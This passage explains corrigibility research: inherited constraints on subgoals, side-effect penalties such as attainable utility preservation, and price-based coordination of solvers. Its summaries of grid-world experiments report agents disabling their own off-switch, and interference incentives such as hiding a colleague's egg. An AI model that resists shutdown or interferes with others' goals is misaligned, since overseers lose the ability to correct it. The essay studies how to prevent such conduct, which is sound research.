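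Someone replied that this seemed right and defended the narrower position that a well-constructed subprocess should at least not subvert the level above it and should allow that level to shut it down. Corrigibility probably involves more than this, such as a focus on the short term, and we shouldn't assume that a subprocess will have all of it. According to a further reply, these two properties originally motivated research on corrigibility.

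Part of the objection depends on the chefs being people. Real chefs want to earn a living for themselves, not as a subgoal of the restaurant's success, but Wentworth and Lorell stipulated that their chef has no such personal goal. Cooking is a subgoal of the restaurant's success, but little is lost if the chefs can't cook while the dining room is full of scaffolding, because there is nobody to cook for.

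The objection does show that a constraint has to specify when it applies. The formula above compares the situation before and after the plan, so it would permit a renovation that leaves the kitchen at least as easy to cook in. If it required every step to stay within the limits, it would forbid the renovation as soon as the builders disconnected the stove. It would also rule out solving a Rubik's cube piece by piece, since that method disturbs finished pieces along the way. A restaurant with a wedding booked for Saturday needs a working stove by then, and the chef can only set that deadline by looking at the parent goal.

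### Limits and forward-checking

In that case, the planner might do better to consult the parent goal directly. After reading Wentworth's reply, the critic who had predicted the batteries described an agent that builds paperclip factories because it wants paperclips. The agent could restrict itself to local, reversible changes as it builds. Or it could look ahead before each action to check whether it conflicts with making paperclips, which the critic called *forward-checking*. The critic expected forward-checking to be more common when planning in simple contexts.

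The last column of the baker's table is a forward check. It shows that the best plan was the bus, which the 5-minute tolerances had excluded.

Forward-checking takes a lot of computation when a planner pursues many subgoals in parallel, because the planner has to consider combinations of plans. Ten subgoals with five possible plans each have 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost 9.8 million. With limits, the planner can check each of the 50 plans against the nine other subgoals, which takes 450 comparisons.

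This saving has a drawback, because plans that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose the baker also wants vanilla, which costs $4, the same as the cocoa. Either purchase leaves her $8 of her $12, enough for the $5 butter, but both together leave her only $4. If she relies on limits, she has to divide the spare $7 between the two errands in advance. The alternative is to put a price on it, which is how another commenter interpreted the constraints.

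Forward-checking also requires more of the process that does it. A subprocess that checks its own actions against the cake has to represent the cake and predict how those actions will affect it. If it then changes its actions based on its predictions, it is adapting to consequences, which is one of the candidate criteria for being a subagent. If the parent process does all the checking, the subprocess can be as simple as the robot on its fixed route, but the parent has to supervise it continuously.

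### When constraints are too strict

The commenter who raised forward-checking also thought that constraints were usually either brittle or too restrictive. For instance, a corrigible agent should try to keep its actions reversible, but this is hard to turn into a rule. Nobody can uncrack an egg, so a strict rule would stop the baker from baking. If she loosens the rule to allow cracked eggs, a clever enough planner may find a harmful action that the new wording also allows. The restaurant's chef would be even worse off if he had to avoid making any possible order harder. He couldn't use a single egg, because the next customer might want an omelette that needs all of them.

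The commenter proposed that an agent use a rough sense of how reversible its actions normally are, and stop to check with its principal, the person it works for, when it might be about to go outside that range. The commenter saw this as a major way corrigibility differs from Wentworth and Lorell's idea, because an agent that merely satisfies constraints may have no principal to ask.

Wentworth wrote elsewhere in the discussion that he didn't particularly expect hard constraints to show up in practice, and had used them to illustrate the concept. This answers the worry about paralysis, but it makes the proposal harder to test, since someone has to decide when to override a soft limit.

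Another comment suggests a compromise for environments too complex to predict well. An AI system dealing with human civilization may find it very hard to calculate how much an action will damage its reputation, so it could adopt overly cautious limits by default and use forward-checking case by case when it has a reason to depart from them. Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter works similarly, and it is just as hard to decide how sensitive its override should be.

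Limits on hindering other subgoals also don't stop a subagent from persuading its parent to change goals. Suppose the baker has sent her brother to the shop for cocoa, and he can't find any but sees lemons. He could phone her and talk her into a lemon cake, which would end his errand without making any of her other subgoals harder. A post from May 2026, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, raises this problem for AI systems that advise people. It groups Wentworth and Lorell's idea with proposals to minimize an AI system's impact, and argues that such proposals can't distinguish good counsel from manipulation, since both change what a person is trying to do. A rule against influencing the baker's choice of cake would stop her brother from talking her into lemon for his own convenience, but it would also stop him from telling her that one of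 her guests is allergic to chocolate.

### Whether subgoals can be separated

All of this assumes that the baker can treat cocoa, eggs and oven as mostly separate. One commenter said that inherited constraints make sense only if the world is *modular*, meaning that a planner can work on a few things while ignoring the influence of nearly everything else, and only if the planner's actions can break or change that modularity.

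The commenter included the second half of the condition because, if nothing could alter which things affect which, every action would preserve the modularity automatically and the planner wouldn't need to take any care over it. Planners alter it all the time by moving things. Most objects directly influence only what is near them, so their positions determine what affects what. The baker can forget about the mixing bowl while she is out because it is safely on the counter. If she leaves it on the edge of a shelf above the eggs, she can't ignore it, because it could fall and break them. The commenter proposed that a planner should keep track of variables like position and preserve them, since they show which parts of the problem it can safely ignore.

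This explains why tidiness is important in a shared kitchen, but it doesn't cover every inherited constraint. When the baker pays $9 for express delivery, she doesn't change what affects what. Money still buys butter, but she has too little left to buy it. One could answer that two errands paid for from the same wallet were never separate, but by that standard few subgoals would be, since most share something, if only the planner's time.

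How modular real plans are is an open question. Another commenter had earlier split their own instrumental goals into smaller and smaller ones to check whether the pieces seemed to be natural units. They didn't, which made the commenter more pessimistic about finding a natural way to divide up plans, although on reflection they didn't think the examples were much evidence. Work on automated planning also gives some reason for caution, because a planner that protected each of Korf's non-serializable subgoals from the others would sometimes be unable to solve the whole problem.

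### Doing without terminal goals

Wentworth and Lorell also ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. It has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so its top-level goals could be of the same kind, and it would avoid interfering with whatever most goals require. They think such an AI system would be much safer, and that its behavior would be predictable and easy for others to ask about. One commenter wanted to know what it would be optimizing for. Others doubted that it would be kind to everyone. One recalled a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night, which disturbed no people but may have disturbed many sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Another observed that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen livable for cockroaches, but thought the idea might still reduce how precisely designers have to specify an AI system's goals. A third argued that the reasoning fails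 in law enforcement and war, where every subgoal has to withstand an opponent and bombs destroy everything around their target. The most serious objection came from a commenter who wrote that once an agent has a decisive advantage over everyone else, nobody else's goals can constrain it. The chef leaves plates for his colleagues because the restaurant needs their cooking, and a chef who could run the whole restaurant alone would have no such reason. Designers could still try to train a powerful system to observe the limits, but it would then observe them because of its training, and the argument from instrumental goals would no longer give it a reason to.

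### An experiment that remains to be done

Wentworth and Lorell suggested both theoretical and practical research. A theorist would choose a class of optimization problems and a way of breaking them into subproblems, check that the expected constraints appear, and write them out. After doing this for several classes, the theorist would look for a common pattern and then for an argument that the pattern is the uniquely right way to describe subproblems. The cocoa formula gives the constraints for one toy case, and its tolerances already depend on details of that case.

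They proposed trying to train instrumental goals into an AI system in place of terminal ones. The restaurant example suggests training a system to work on top-level goals alongside many copies of itself, or alongside other systems, in a fairly general environment and then observing its behavior. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt at this experiment. Anthropic has reported that current AI agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and result, but stumble when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The chefs in the restaurant example are peers of this kind, except that they all want the same thing.

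That exception would make the experiment's results hard to interpret. If the trained systems left plates for each other, they might have learned to respect what other plans require, or they might only have learned that they were all on the same team. To find out which, the experimenters would have to put one of the systems in a kitchen with cooks who work for a different restaurant and count the plates it leaves for them.

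## Measuring how far one pursuit hinders others

Counting the plates that one cook leaves for another is a crude measure of how much they hinder each other. The other cook may be short of eggs, not plates, and a dishwasher may have been about to clear the plates away. A better measure has to cover whatever the other cook might want to do and exclude changes that would have happened anyway.

AI safety researchers have developed such measures since the late 2010s to deal with *side effects*, changes an AI system makes while pursuing an objective that doesn't mention them. In a standard example, a robot breaks a vase on the shortest path across a room. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so some researchers measure lost options instead. Breaking the vase counts as harm because nobody can put flowers in it later. One commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And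 Friendlier Kind Of Thing* thought its idea sounded a lot like one of these measures, attainable utility preservation, and suspected that work on that measure already contained much of the mathematics.

### Attainable utility preservation

This measure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The *Q-value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Each reward function has its own Q-values, so a program can estimate how well it could do at a goal it isn't pursuing.

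Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the program a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real task. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which it changes the program's prospects on them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The program then maximizes an adjusted reward:

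R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task, Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the program is. Suppose a chef could expect scores of 10, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals if he does nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 if he bakes a cake. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, he loses 0.67 × 4/20, or about 0.13 points, for baking.

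The rise from 4 to 5 adds to the penalty just as a fall would. Turner and colleagues count improvements because designers may need to switch a program off and correct it. By hiding from them, the program keeps the ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, which it would lose if it did nothing. A rule that counted only losses would not penalize hiding. But counting improvements can also penalize wiping down a counter, since a clean counter improves the program's prospects, and Wentworth and Lorell expect their chef to do this gladly.

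Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The program could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. A standard learner pushed the crate, bumped into the human and disabled the switch. The full method avoided all five mistakes, even with randomly generated auxiliary functions, but it planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. A version without a model still disabled the switch, because its penalty covered only one step and most of the consequences appeared later.

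### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the observation that side effects matter because people may want the program to do something else afterwards. They treat the current task as the first of two and reward the program for being able to do the second, whatever it turns out to be:

r(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

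F(i) is the probability that the later task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete task i from situation s. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so a slow task is worth less than a quick one and an impossible task is worth nothing. The weight β sets how much the later task matters. D(s) is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

Krakovna and colleagues give every possible goal situation the same probability, but a chef knows that some orders are more likely than others. In this invented example, a chef is finishing a pie with one egg left, and the shops are closed. He can brush the crust with the egg for a reward of 1, or with milk for a reward of 0.8, because milk leaves the crust duller. Either choice takes one step and ends the task. One more order will come in, and γ is 0.9.

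| Next order | Probability | What it needs | Value if he keeps the egg | Value if he uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omelette | 0.5 | An egg and 2 steps | 0.81 | 0 |
| Tomato soup | 0.3 | 2 steps | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Pancakes | 0.2 | An egg and 2 steps, or a banana and 4 steps | 0.81 | 0.656 |

If he keeps the egg, the later order is worth 0.81 whatever it is. If he uses the egg, the later order is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.656, or about 0.374. With β at 1, the totals are 1.61 for milk and 1.374 for egg, so he uses milk. If the probabilities were instead 0.1 for an omelette and 0.7 for soup, the later order would be worth about 0.698 without the egg. The total for using the egg would then be 1.698, more than the 1.61 for milk, so he would brush the egg on the pie.

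A reward for *reversibility*, the ability to return to the starting situation, can't make this distinction. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this reward treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike, since neither can be undone. Once a task requires one irreversible step, the reward no longer discourages others.

Now suppose a colleague is about to boil the last egg for her lunch. If the chef hides it, the later order is worth 0.81 to him instead of 0.374, so the formula rewards him for taking her lunch. Krakovna and colleagues call this an *interference incentive*. A program has one if, with the reward for its current task removed, it could earn more by departing from its *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing.

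They remove the incentive by imagining a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The program gets credit for a later task only when both it and this reference agent would have completed the task:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Here s′ is the reference agent's situation. If nothing is random, the formula gives the smaller of the two agents' values. An omelette would have been impossible if the chef had done nothing, so hiding the egg earns him nothing. If nobody else had wanted the egg, the reference agent would still have it, and the original calculation would still apply.

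The corrected formula still doesn't protect the colleague's lunch if the chef considers only his three possible orders. The combined value of those orders is 0.374 whether he brushes the pie with her egg or she eats it, and brushing makes his pie shinier. To protect her lunch, he would have to include it among the later tasks.

Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test in a grid world where a sushi dish moves along a belt toward a customer. Without a baseline policy, the program took the sushi off the belt. With a baseline policy, it left the sushi alone and also avoided side effects in the other worlds where the researchers could compute the values exactly. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In the largest puzzle, with three boxes and three coins, the program using it averaged 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for a program with no auxiliary reward.

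### Other agents' plans and goals

These measures concern what the acting program could do later, which may not reflect what anyone else could do. For example, if a tall robot puts a bowl on a high shelf, the robot can still reach it but a shorter cook can't.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) therefore measures effects on other agents. It uses classical planning and assumes that one agent carries out a plan before another acts, like roommates who take turns cooking in the same kitchen. A plan has a *goal side effect* if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a *policy side effect* if the other agent can no longer reach the goal by following a particular policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy side effect resembles a threat to a causal link, except that the threatened plan belongs to another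 agent.

If a roommate takes the only whisk away, he causes a goal side effect, because nobody else can make meringue. If he leaves a locked bicycle in front of the pantry, he causes only a policy side effect, because he blocks the next cook's usual route but she can still go around through the hall. Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have reached the goal, but a policy side effect isn't always a goal side effect.

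Klassen and colleagues score a plan by listing the goals other agents might pursue, giving each a weight, and adding up the weights of those the plan makes unreachable. The weights can represent how likely someone is to pursue each goal or how important it is to keep it available. The planner turns this into an ordinary cost-minimization problem. It completes its own task, tries each listed goal from the resulting situation, and incurs a cost for every goal it gives up on.

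In one test world, a robot truck leaves oil wherever it goes, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route to its factory blocks all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean at most three squares, and a plan that preserves as many goals as possible blocks only one. Finding that plan took 38 seconds, while finding the direct route took half a second.

Klassen and colleagues also tried minimizing the number of facts that a plan changed beyond its goal. In one problem, this reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open, so changing fewer facts does not always hinder others less.

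Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning and allow for partial hindrance. When the acting agent finishes in situation s′, it receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The first term is the agent's own reward r₁, weighted by α₁. Each V is a possible *value function*, which gives the total reward someone else could expect from s′, and P(V) is its probability. The weight α₂ controls how much others' expected reward counts.

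In an experiment using a version of this formula for simultaneous action, two agents needed the same key to make a box, and each lost a point per step. An acting agent with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. Returning the key would lower its score by one point and raise the other's by 90, so it returned the key once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first, which lowered its own score by eight points and raised the other's by eight, leaving their total at −58.

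The agent in this experiment actively helps. To make it only avoid harm, Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. In their example, agents leave a doll somewhere for the next one to play with. Under the original formula, the acting agent moves the doll closer to most of the others, but under the harm-avoiding version it leaves the doll in place, because moving it would put it farther from one of them.

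These methods require some knowledge of what other agents can do and might want. Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to get a realistic distribution over value functions, and they acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

### The baseline problem

The measures also differ in what they treat as the normal state of affairs.

| Measure | What it compares | Baseline |
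|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The agent's own prospects on auxiliary goals, counting gains and losses | Doing nothing for one step |
| Krakovna and colleagues | The agent's own ability to complete possible later tasks, counting only losses | Following a default policy from the start |
| Klassen and colleagues | Whether others can still reach their goals or follow their policies | The starting situation |
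| Alamdari and colleagues, harm-avoiding version | Other agents' expected rewards, counting only losses | The starting situation |

The starting situation is the simplest baseline, but using it can mean treating an agent as responsible for changes it didn't cause. Clocks advance and milk goes sour no matter what a chef does. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, a version using this baseline stopped the pallet it should have left alone. Klassen and colleagues avoid the problem because classical planning assumes that only the planned actions change anything.

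Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted excludes those changes but creates another bad incentive. If a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have fallen off and broken if the robot had never acted. Turner and colleagues' agent did this when it used that baseline. They avoid the problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so leaving the vase alone once it is safe brings no penalty.

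Krakovna and colleagues found a case where this stepwise comparison fails. A robot has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot gets a penalty for opening the door because the predicted effects include the broken vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the robot gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and gains nothing by closing it. If the robot instead compares the outcome with never having left the house, it has a reason to close the door.

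Closing the door and returning the vase to the belt both undo something the robot did earlier. The two cases differ because saving the vase was the task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the longer comparison and distinguishing these cases through the task reward, for instance by rewarding every situation in which the vase is intact.

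Researchers haven't settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise comparison but penalizes only losses. By Turner and colleagues' argument, such a penalty wouldn't discourage a program from avoiding shutdown.

Chance makes the baseline even harder to define. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who enters a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The program shouldn't stop the person in those cases, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90 percent. Ideally it would know which case it was in, but they don't know how to arrange this outside a simulation. Their proof that the method avoids interference covers only deterministic worlds. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. For example, a chef who stands still while oil heats on the stove could burn down the kitchen.

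### Which goals to protect, and how strongly

Turner and colleagues' success with random goals suggests that an agent needn't know exactly what to protect. In one experiment, five random functions were enough. They explain that one accident can obstruct many goals; spilled paint, for example, affects everything that requires a clean floor. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar assumption about plates and counter space. The experiments support the assumption only for the agent's own prospects in very small worlds. The tall robot shows how the agent's prospects can diverge from other people's.

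*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on harder problems. Alamdari and colleagues report that it worked well there with a single auxiliary function generated by a neural network. Turner and coauthors advised developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty, and warned that a penalty might reduce performance on the main task and tempt companies to cut corners. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed the field in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). They judged the early results promising but found that important challenges remained.

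Choosing how strongly to protect other goals is also hard. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with the weight λ set above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing would have made all the auxiliary goals unreachable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on their method but adjusts this weight while the system is running, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so someone still has to choose what to score.

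*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which a penalty made AI agents less harmful but also less helpful. The agents, built on language models, could grant favors that sometimes harmed an absent team. When this harm was penalized, it occurred in 24.1 percent of what the paper calls trap favors, down from 43.9 percent. The agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of errors that the agents' earlier actions had caused seemed instead to help them find safer ways to grant favors.

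### Hindrance through false beliefs

Moving the eggs to another shelf hinders a cook only if the cook doesn't know where they went, so a measure that assumes everyone can see everything misses this hindrance.

In *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023), Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith define an *epistemic side effect* as a change in an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the acting system's objective didn't specify. Moving the eggs without telling anyone gives the next cook a false belief, even though nobody has lied to him. An AI system can also leave people ignorant, or harm them by revealing something true. In one example, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, and he goes there and catches a disease.

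They adapt the method from *Be Considerate* by replacing V(s) with V(h, s), where h is the history of what the other agent has observed and done, and s is the actual situation. The other agent's behavior is determined by h, and the results of that behavior are determined by s.

To test this, they simulated a kitchen in which a robot cooks with utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a right-hand cupboard. Afterwards, a human comes in who hasn't seen what the robot did and can't see into closed cupboards. An ordinary robot puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. A robot that considers the human but assumes he can see everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, where he could reach it in fewer steps. A robot that accounts for his limited observations puts each item back where he expects it, and loses four points by doing so.

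The table gives the human's additional loss in each experiment.

| Experiment | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes he sees everything | Robot that considers his observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| He wants utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| He wants dishes and will check only one cupboard | He never finishes | 0 | 0 |
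| The robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard reveals food that he doesn't know has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The experiments used a hand-written set of possible policies for the human, so the results don't show that a robot could work out a real person's beliefs. The method also doesn't penalize false beliefs as such. If the next cook never needs the eggs, the robot can leave him mistaken about them without penalty.

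### What the measures say about subagents

None of these measures requires the hindered thing to be an agent. Turner and colleagues measure the effect on randomly generated goals that nobody pursues, and Krakovna and colleagues include tasks that may never arise. Alamdari and colleagues want their agent to consider passive processes such as waterways. Similarly, one could calculate how much a baker's trip for cocoa delays her errand for butter without knowing whether anything in her mind counts as a butter subagent.

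Hindering something through a false belief is different, because only something with beliefs can be hindered this way. The subgoal "mix the batter" has no beliefs about where the eggs are, so if moving them makes it harder to mix the batter, this is because whoever does the mixing will look in the wrong place.

A high score for this kind of hindrance doesn't prove that whatever is being hindered has beliefs. Klassen and colleagues represent how a policy depends on past observations, but they don't represent beliefs explicitly. Their formula would give the same result if the human who checks a single cupboard were replaced by a mechanical arm programmed to reach into it. One way to tell the two apart is to leave a note saying where the dishes are. A person who can read it will go to the other cupboard, while the arm will reach into the empty one again. But something that responds to the note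 may still not be an agent. A kitchen's inventory program can correct its record of where the eggs are when someone enters the right location, without having to decide what to do with the eggs.

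## Coordinating separate solvers by prices

A planner that measures how each action hinders every other subgoal must make many predictions. It can avoid much of this work by pricing what the subgoals share, such as oven time or money, and charging each subgoal for what it uses. Whoever bakes the cake then doesn't have to know who else needs the oven, because the price already reflects how much the others need it.

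### A market inside one mind

A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* imagined being a powerful AI system that runs a huge number of robots but can't plan all their movements jointly. The commenter would set up an internal "free market" with virtual prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, then cycle through the decisions, looking for ways to "make money" on each one and updating the prices.

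In this picture, a subprocess avoids interfering with the others by respecting virtual property rights. It can use the oven only for the hours it has paid for, and it may have to buy an allowance to make noise or heat. Wentworth, who had used hard constraints only as an illustration, restated his idea in market terms, suggesting that many different top-level goals lead to similar divisions of property rights, so a system that respects that division would be generally corrigible. Nobody in the discussion showed that different goals lead to similar divisions.

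A price can allow plans that a fixed limit would exclude. When the baker refused to make any other subgoal more than 5 minutes harder, she ruled out taking the bus for cocoa, which was her best plan. If she instead sets a price of one minute for every minute a plan adds to another subgoal, the bus comes to 8 + 7 = 15 minutes and walking comes to 20, so she takes the bus.

### Two solvers and one oven

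Suppose a restaurant has 10 oven-hours a day to divide between bread and cake. Each has its own *solver*, a program that finds the best plan for one subgoal. Baking bread for x hours adds 6√x points to the restaurant's success, and baking cake for y hours adds 8√y. Because of the square roots, each extra hour adds less than the one before. The first hour of bread adds 6 points and the second adds about 2.5.

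The restaurant's problem is to maximize 6√x + 8√y, subject to x + y ≤ 10. The standard method combines the objective and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian, which subtracts λ points for every hour above 10:

L = 6√x + 8√y − λ(x + y − 10)

Rearranging the terms gives

L = (6√x − λx) + (8√y − λy) + 10λ

The first bracket contains only x and the second only y, so once λ is fixed, each solver can maximize its own bracket independently. Each bracket is a payoff minus a charge of λ points per hour, so λ is the price of an oven-hour.

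The bread solver does best when the rate at which baking time adds points equals the price λ, so 3/√x = λ and x = 9/λ². For cake, 4/√y = λ, so y = 16/λ². Together they use 25/λ² hours, which equals 10 when λ = √2.5, or about 1.58. The solvers then choose 3.6 hours for bread and 6.4 for cake, for a total of 31.6 points, compared with 31.3 for an equal split.

This λ is also the oven's *shadow price*, the rate at which the best total improves as hours are added. A full eleventh hour would add 1.54 points, slightly less than 1.58, because each added hour is worth less than the one before.

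Neither solver needs information about the other's payoff. If a wedding order raises the cake payoff to 12√y, the price rises to 2.12 and the bread solver cuts back to 2 hours without any information about the wedding.

The commenter who proposed the internal market claimed that companies rarely charge their own departments this way and make much better decisions when they do. In the commenter's example, the charge for a couch that takes up 4 of a warehouse's 4,000 square meters is 0.1 percent of the upkeep. But that charge is an average cost, which can differ a lot from a shadow price. The shadow price of the couch's space is zero if the warehouse is half empty, because the couch displaces nothing, but it may be far above the charge if the warehouse is full and turning away valuable stock.

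### Finding the price

The calculation above used both payoffs to find λ. A parent process that doesn't know the payoffs can find the price by trial and error. It announces a price, adds up the hours that the solvers request, and raises the price if they request too many or lowers it if they request too few. Here the parent starts at 1 point per hour and changes the price by 0.05 for every hour of excess or shortfall:

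| Round | Price | Bread hours | Cake hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 16.00 | 25.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.94 | 5.22 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.27 | 5.82 | 9.09 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 3.46 | 6.15 | 9.61 |

By the fifth round the total is 9.85, and it keeps approaching 10. But if the parent changes the price by 0.2 per hour instead, the price ends up jumping back and forth between values below 1.3 and values above 2.3 and never settles.

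Economists once debated whether a whole country could work like this. Friedman recounts in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy* that Ludwig von Mises argued that rational economic calculation was impossible without markets and trade. The socialist economists Abba Lerner and Oskar Lange answered with a model in which households freely choose their jobs and purchases, and a Central Planning Board proposes the prices. The parent process in the restaurant plays the same role as the board, but its job is easier because it prices only one resource, the oven.

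### Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition

Sometimes the right price doesn't determine how much a solver should use. Suppose bread is worth 2 points per hour for up to 7 hours, when the dough runs out, and cake is worth 3 points per hour for up to 6 hours, when the batter runs out. With 10 hours available, the best plan gives cake 6 and bread 4, for 26 points. The shadow price is 2, because an extra hour would go to bread. At that price the bread solver breaks even on every hour, so 4 hours scores no better than 0 or 7. If the price is slightly lower, the solver requests all 7 hours, and if it is slightly higher, it requests none.

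In 1960 the mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method that handles such cases. It applies to *linear programs*, problems whose payoffs and limits are all linear. A central calculation called the *master problem* keeps track of the shared resources, and the solvers send it proposals:

1. The master problem finds the best mixture of the proposals received so far, along with the shadow prices that go with it.
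2. Each solver looks for the plan with the highest payoff minus charges at those prices, within its own limits.
3. If that plan beats everything the solver has already proposed, the solver submits it, and the process repeats.
4. When no solver has anything better to propose, the current mixture is optimal.

In the example, both solvers first propose baking nothing, so the oven's price is 0. At that price, the bread solver proposes 7 hours for 14 points and the cake solver proposes 6 hours for 18. Together these take 13 hours, so the master problem combines the whole cake proposal with four-sevenths of the bread proposal, which raises the price to 2. Neither solver can improve on its proposal at the new price, so the procedure stops with the best plan.

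The master problem never receives information about dough or batter. This is useful when each subgoal has thousands of its own limits and shares only a few resources with the rest. But the master problem still assigns 4 hours to bread, so the solvers don't settle everything among themselves.

### Tasks that can't be divided

Both methods rely on solvers being able to use a little more or less oven time. Now suppose the restaurant has two roasts, each of which needs 6 of the 10 oven-hours and is worth 12 points when finished and nothing before that. At any price below 2 points per hour, both roasts are worth cooking, and the solvers request 12 hours in total. Above 2, they request none. At exactly 2, each solver breaks even, so together they might request 12, 6 or 0 hours. They never request 10 at any price, so no price clears the market.

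The restaurant can score at most 12 points, by cooking one roast. The Dantzig–Wolfe procedure would arrive at 20 points by cooking one roast completely and the other for two-thirds of its time, but the second roast would be undercooked and have to be thrown away.

Besides leaving 4 hours unused, a price may fail to lead to the best plan. Suppose one roast needs 6 hours and is worth 13 points, and two hams need 5 hours each and are worth 10 points each. The restaurant should cook the hams, for 20 points. But the hams are worth 2 points per hour and the roast is worth 2.17, so at any price low enough for the hams, the solvers also request time for the roast, for a total of 16 hours. At a price between 2 and 2.17, they request time only for the roast. The restaurant could exclude the roast by selling the oven in two 5-hour blocks, but it wouldn't know to do this until it had worked out that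 the hams were the better choice.

Indivisible tasks cause less trouble when there are many of them and each is small compared with the supply. With 1,000 oven-hours and 200 of the 12-point roasts, the restaurant can cook 166 roasts for 1,992 points. If it could cook fractions of roasts, it would get at most 2,000. Prices are therefore better suited to coordinating thousands of minor subgoals than two or three major ones.

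### Side effects and payoffs that depend on others

Solvers also make worse choices when prices leave out some of the harm they do. This happens in the bread and cake example with square-root payoffs if each hour of bread baking also heats the kitchen and ruins one point's worth of chocolates. If the price covers only the oven, the bread solver still uses 3.6 hours, and the restaurant is left with 28.0 points after losing 3.6 points of chocolates. If the price also includes one point per hour for the heat, the bread solver uses about 1.6 hours, cake gets 8.4, and the restaurant makes 29.2 points after the damage.

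The commenter with the internal market expected to handle side effects like this by inventing allowances and pricing them. A single mind has no rivals to bargain with and no information hidden from itself, so it could add a price whenever it noticed a new side effect. Economists take a similar approach to real markets. In an MIT lecture on why the welfare theorems, which connect competitive markets with efficient outcomes, fail, Townsend (2020) covers proposals for new market structures that would eliminate such effects. But a planner has to notice a side effect before it can price it, and pricing kitchen heat won't protect the chocolates until someone has connected the heat with the bread.

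Payoffs can also depend on what others receive. In one commenter's example, a rich person buys a Gucci bag, and a poorer person buys one to look rich. The bag no longer seems exclusive, so the rich person stops wanting it, and then the poorer person does too. Once nobody has the bag, it seems exclusive again and the cycle restarts. The commenter concluded that this market has no equilibrium and its prices fluctuate forever. A planner in charge of both people could stop the cycle by charging the second buyer for the exclusivity that the first one loses, but the planner would then need a different price for each buyer.

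The same commenter gave social media as an example of how there can be more than one equilibrium. If people prefer whichever of two platforms the others are on, everyone may end up on either. Suppose two cooks share recipes. Each gains 5 points if both measure in grams, 3 if both measure in cups, and nothing if they differ. When both use cups, a cook who switches alone loses 3 points. A parent process could move both cooks to grams by charging more than 3 points for using cups, but only if it already knew that grams were better.

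### When an optimal allocation has prices

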